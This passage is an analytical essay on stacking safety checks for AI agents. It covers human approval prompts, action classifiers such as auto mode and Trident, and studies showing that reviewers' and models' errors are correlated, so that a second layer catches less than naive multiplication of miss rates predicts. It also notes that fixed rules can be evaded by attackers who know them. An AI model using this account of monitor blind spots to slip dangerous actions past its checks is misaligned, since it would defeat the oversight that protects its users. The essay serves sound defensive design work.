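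A fixed rule should choose at least some of the cases in which a person is asked to confirm an action. If the classifier alone chose them, it could fail by never asking, and the person would offer no protection. The clinic could require confirmation for every deletion on the live system when there is no current backup, since software can check both conditions.

The reviewer also needs the relevant information, so Trident's approval request shows the exact call and marks which details came from untrusted sources. Approval covers that call only once. In its main benchmark, Trident sent about one request per run. Every run contained an attack, but only 5.7 to 8.8 per cent of the requests showed the attacker's call. The share would be far lower in ordinary use, and people who see almost only harmless requests may stop reading them.

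Anthropic's testers refused less often as they answered more prompts, which is a good reason to keep the number of prompts small. Prompts also require someone to answer them. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and its classifier keeps blocking the agent, Anthropic says the program ends the process.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than it seems

If one reviewer misses a tenth of dangerous actions, it is tempting to think that two such reviewers would miss only a hundredth. Suppose an action runs only if reviewers A and B both allow it. Let a and b be the shares of dangerous actions that each would miss alone. Then

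P(both miss) = a × P(B misses, given that A misses).

If their errors are unrelated, A's miss says nothing about B, so the last factor is b and the result is ab. With a and b both at 10 per cent, that gives 1 per cent. But if B misses everything A misses, the last factor is 1 and the pair still misses 10 per cent. In general,

P(both miss) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)),

where φ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated.

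Anthropic's study of professional testers gives enough figures to check a real pair, the testers and auto mode. The counts below cover the 1,053 dangerous commands that both judged.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

If auto mode's errors and the testers' errors were unrelated, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053), and the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 that auto mode missed. Instead, both missed 110, and the testers refused six.

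Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would therefore have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent, mainly because the testers refused so few dangerous commands of any kind. The correlation between their errors and auto mode's also removed more than half of the small reduction they might have achieved. A gap this large would be unusual if the errors were unrelated, but six is a small number, and the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same commands. A more attentive reviewer could reduce the miss rate much further.

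Errors can coincide without any contact between the reviewers, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of dangerous commands are hard and each reviewer misses 55 per cent of those, but only 5 per cent of the rest. Each then misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, together they miss

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 per cent,

which is more than three times the 1 per cent that simple multiplication predicts.

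### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety systems ran two or more programs written by separate teams and compared their outputs. The engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes. In Gothenburg, for example, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the others were each correct in more than 99 per cent of the tests.

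Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, unrelated errors would have produced about 126. One pair, from different universities, failed together 325 times, when about two would have been expected. In two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

The common mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

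They tested only one problem, using short programs, and they warn against concluding that multiple versions never help. Their result shows that the benefit can be much smaller than multiplying the versions' failure rates would predict, even when the programmers work separately.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models have more in common than those students did, since many learn from similar text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors,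 even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement between models, with those that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

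These figures don't translate directly to an action classifier. A classifier can miss a dangerous action only by allowing it, so two classifiers that miss the same action always agree on the wrong answer. The relevant question is whether they miss the same actions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something closer to this. Nine models from seven companies each judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

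k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2,

where k is the number of models. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli chose sentences on which people themselves often disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. If two classifiers that each missed 10 per cent of dangerous actions had this correlation, they would together miss about 4.5 per cent.

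*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studied a different kind of task, forecasting, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested pairs of checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models.

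| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted if errors are unrelated | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two models both missed the same action almost five times as often as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The rules and the model both missed the same action about as often as predicted, probably because a pattern-matcher and a language model fail on different actions. The two models in the table came from the same company, but pairing models from different companies brought little or no clear improvement.

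This is good evidence for combining different methods, though Yang does not claim to prove that the errors of rules and models are unrelated. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 53 per cent on one collection of actions from areas they were not designed for. A fixed rule is a useful second check only if it covers the kind of action the agent is about to take.

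### Is another layer worth it?

Every extra layer adds expense and delay. Trident cost 10 to 24 cents per run on its main benchmark, while an unprotected agent cost between half a cent and 4.5 cents. Its designers present it as a system for sensitive work, where the extra cost is acceptable. Extra layers also wrongly block more harmless actions. If an action must pass two checks, and each wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, together they block up to 0.8 per cent. In a job with 300 harmless calls, that means up to about two wrong blocks instead of one.

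False confidence may be more dangerous. Two layers that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 would miss one in a million if their errors were unrelated, but confirming that figure would take millions of dangerous test actions. Anthropic's early test of auto mode had 52 real ones. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. A designer who multiplies the miss rates anyway may give the agent more power than the evidence supports. People may also check less carefully if they believe another layer will catch what they miss.

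These are good arguments against adding a reviewer to everything. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person has to approve each one that auto mode allows. At the rates in Anthropic's study, auto mode would miss about 1.1 dangerous actions, and the person would catch about one in 20 of those. If each harmful action counts as 100 units of loss, the person's review would prevent fewer than 6 units and require almost 10,000 prompts. The review is worthwhile only if the loss from answering a prompt is less than a thousandth of the loss from a wrong block.

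The objection is much weaker against limits that don't require judgment. If the assistant's credentials can't erase backups, the backups survive even when the policy writer, the classifier and the person all make the same mistake.

A designer can test a proposed layer on the dangerous actions that the existing layers miss, because the layer's overall accuracy can be misleading. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the fixed rules, their miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting requests for human review as misses. But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any combination of three models had missed. Similarly, if the clinic already has a classifier and wants to prevent lost records, recoverable deletion would probably help more than a second classifier. It would not help with a test result sent to the wrong K. Lee, where a fixed rule about recipients would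 be more useful.
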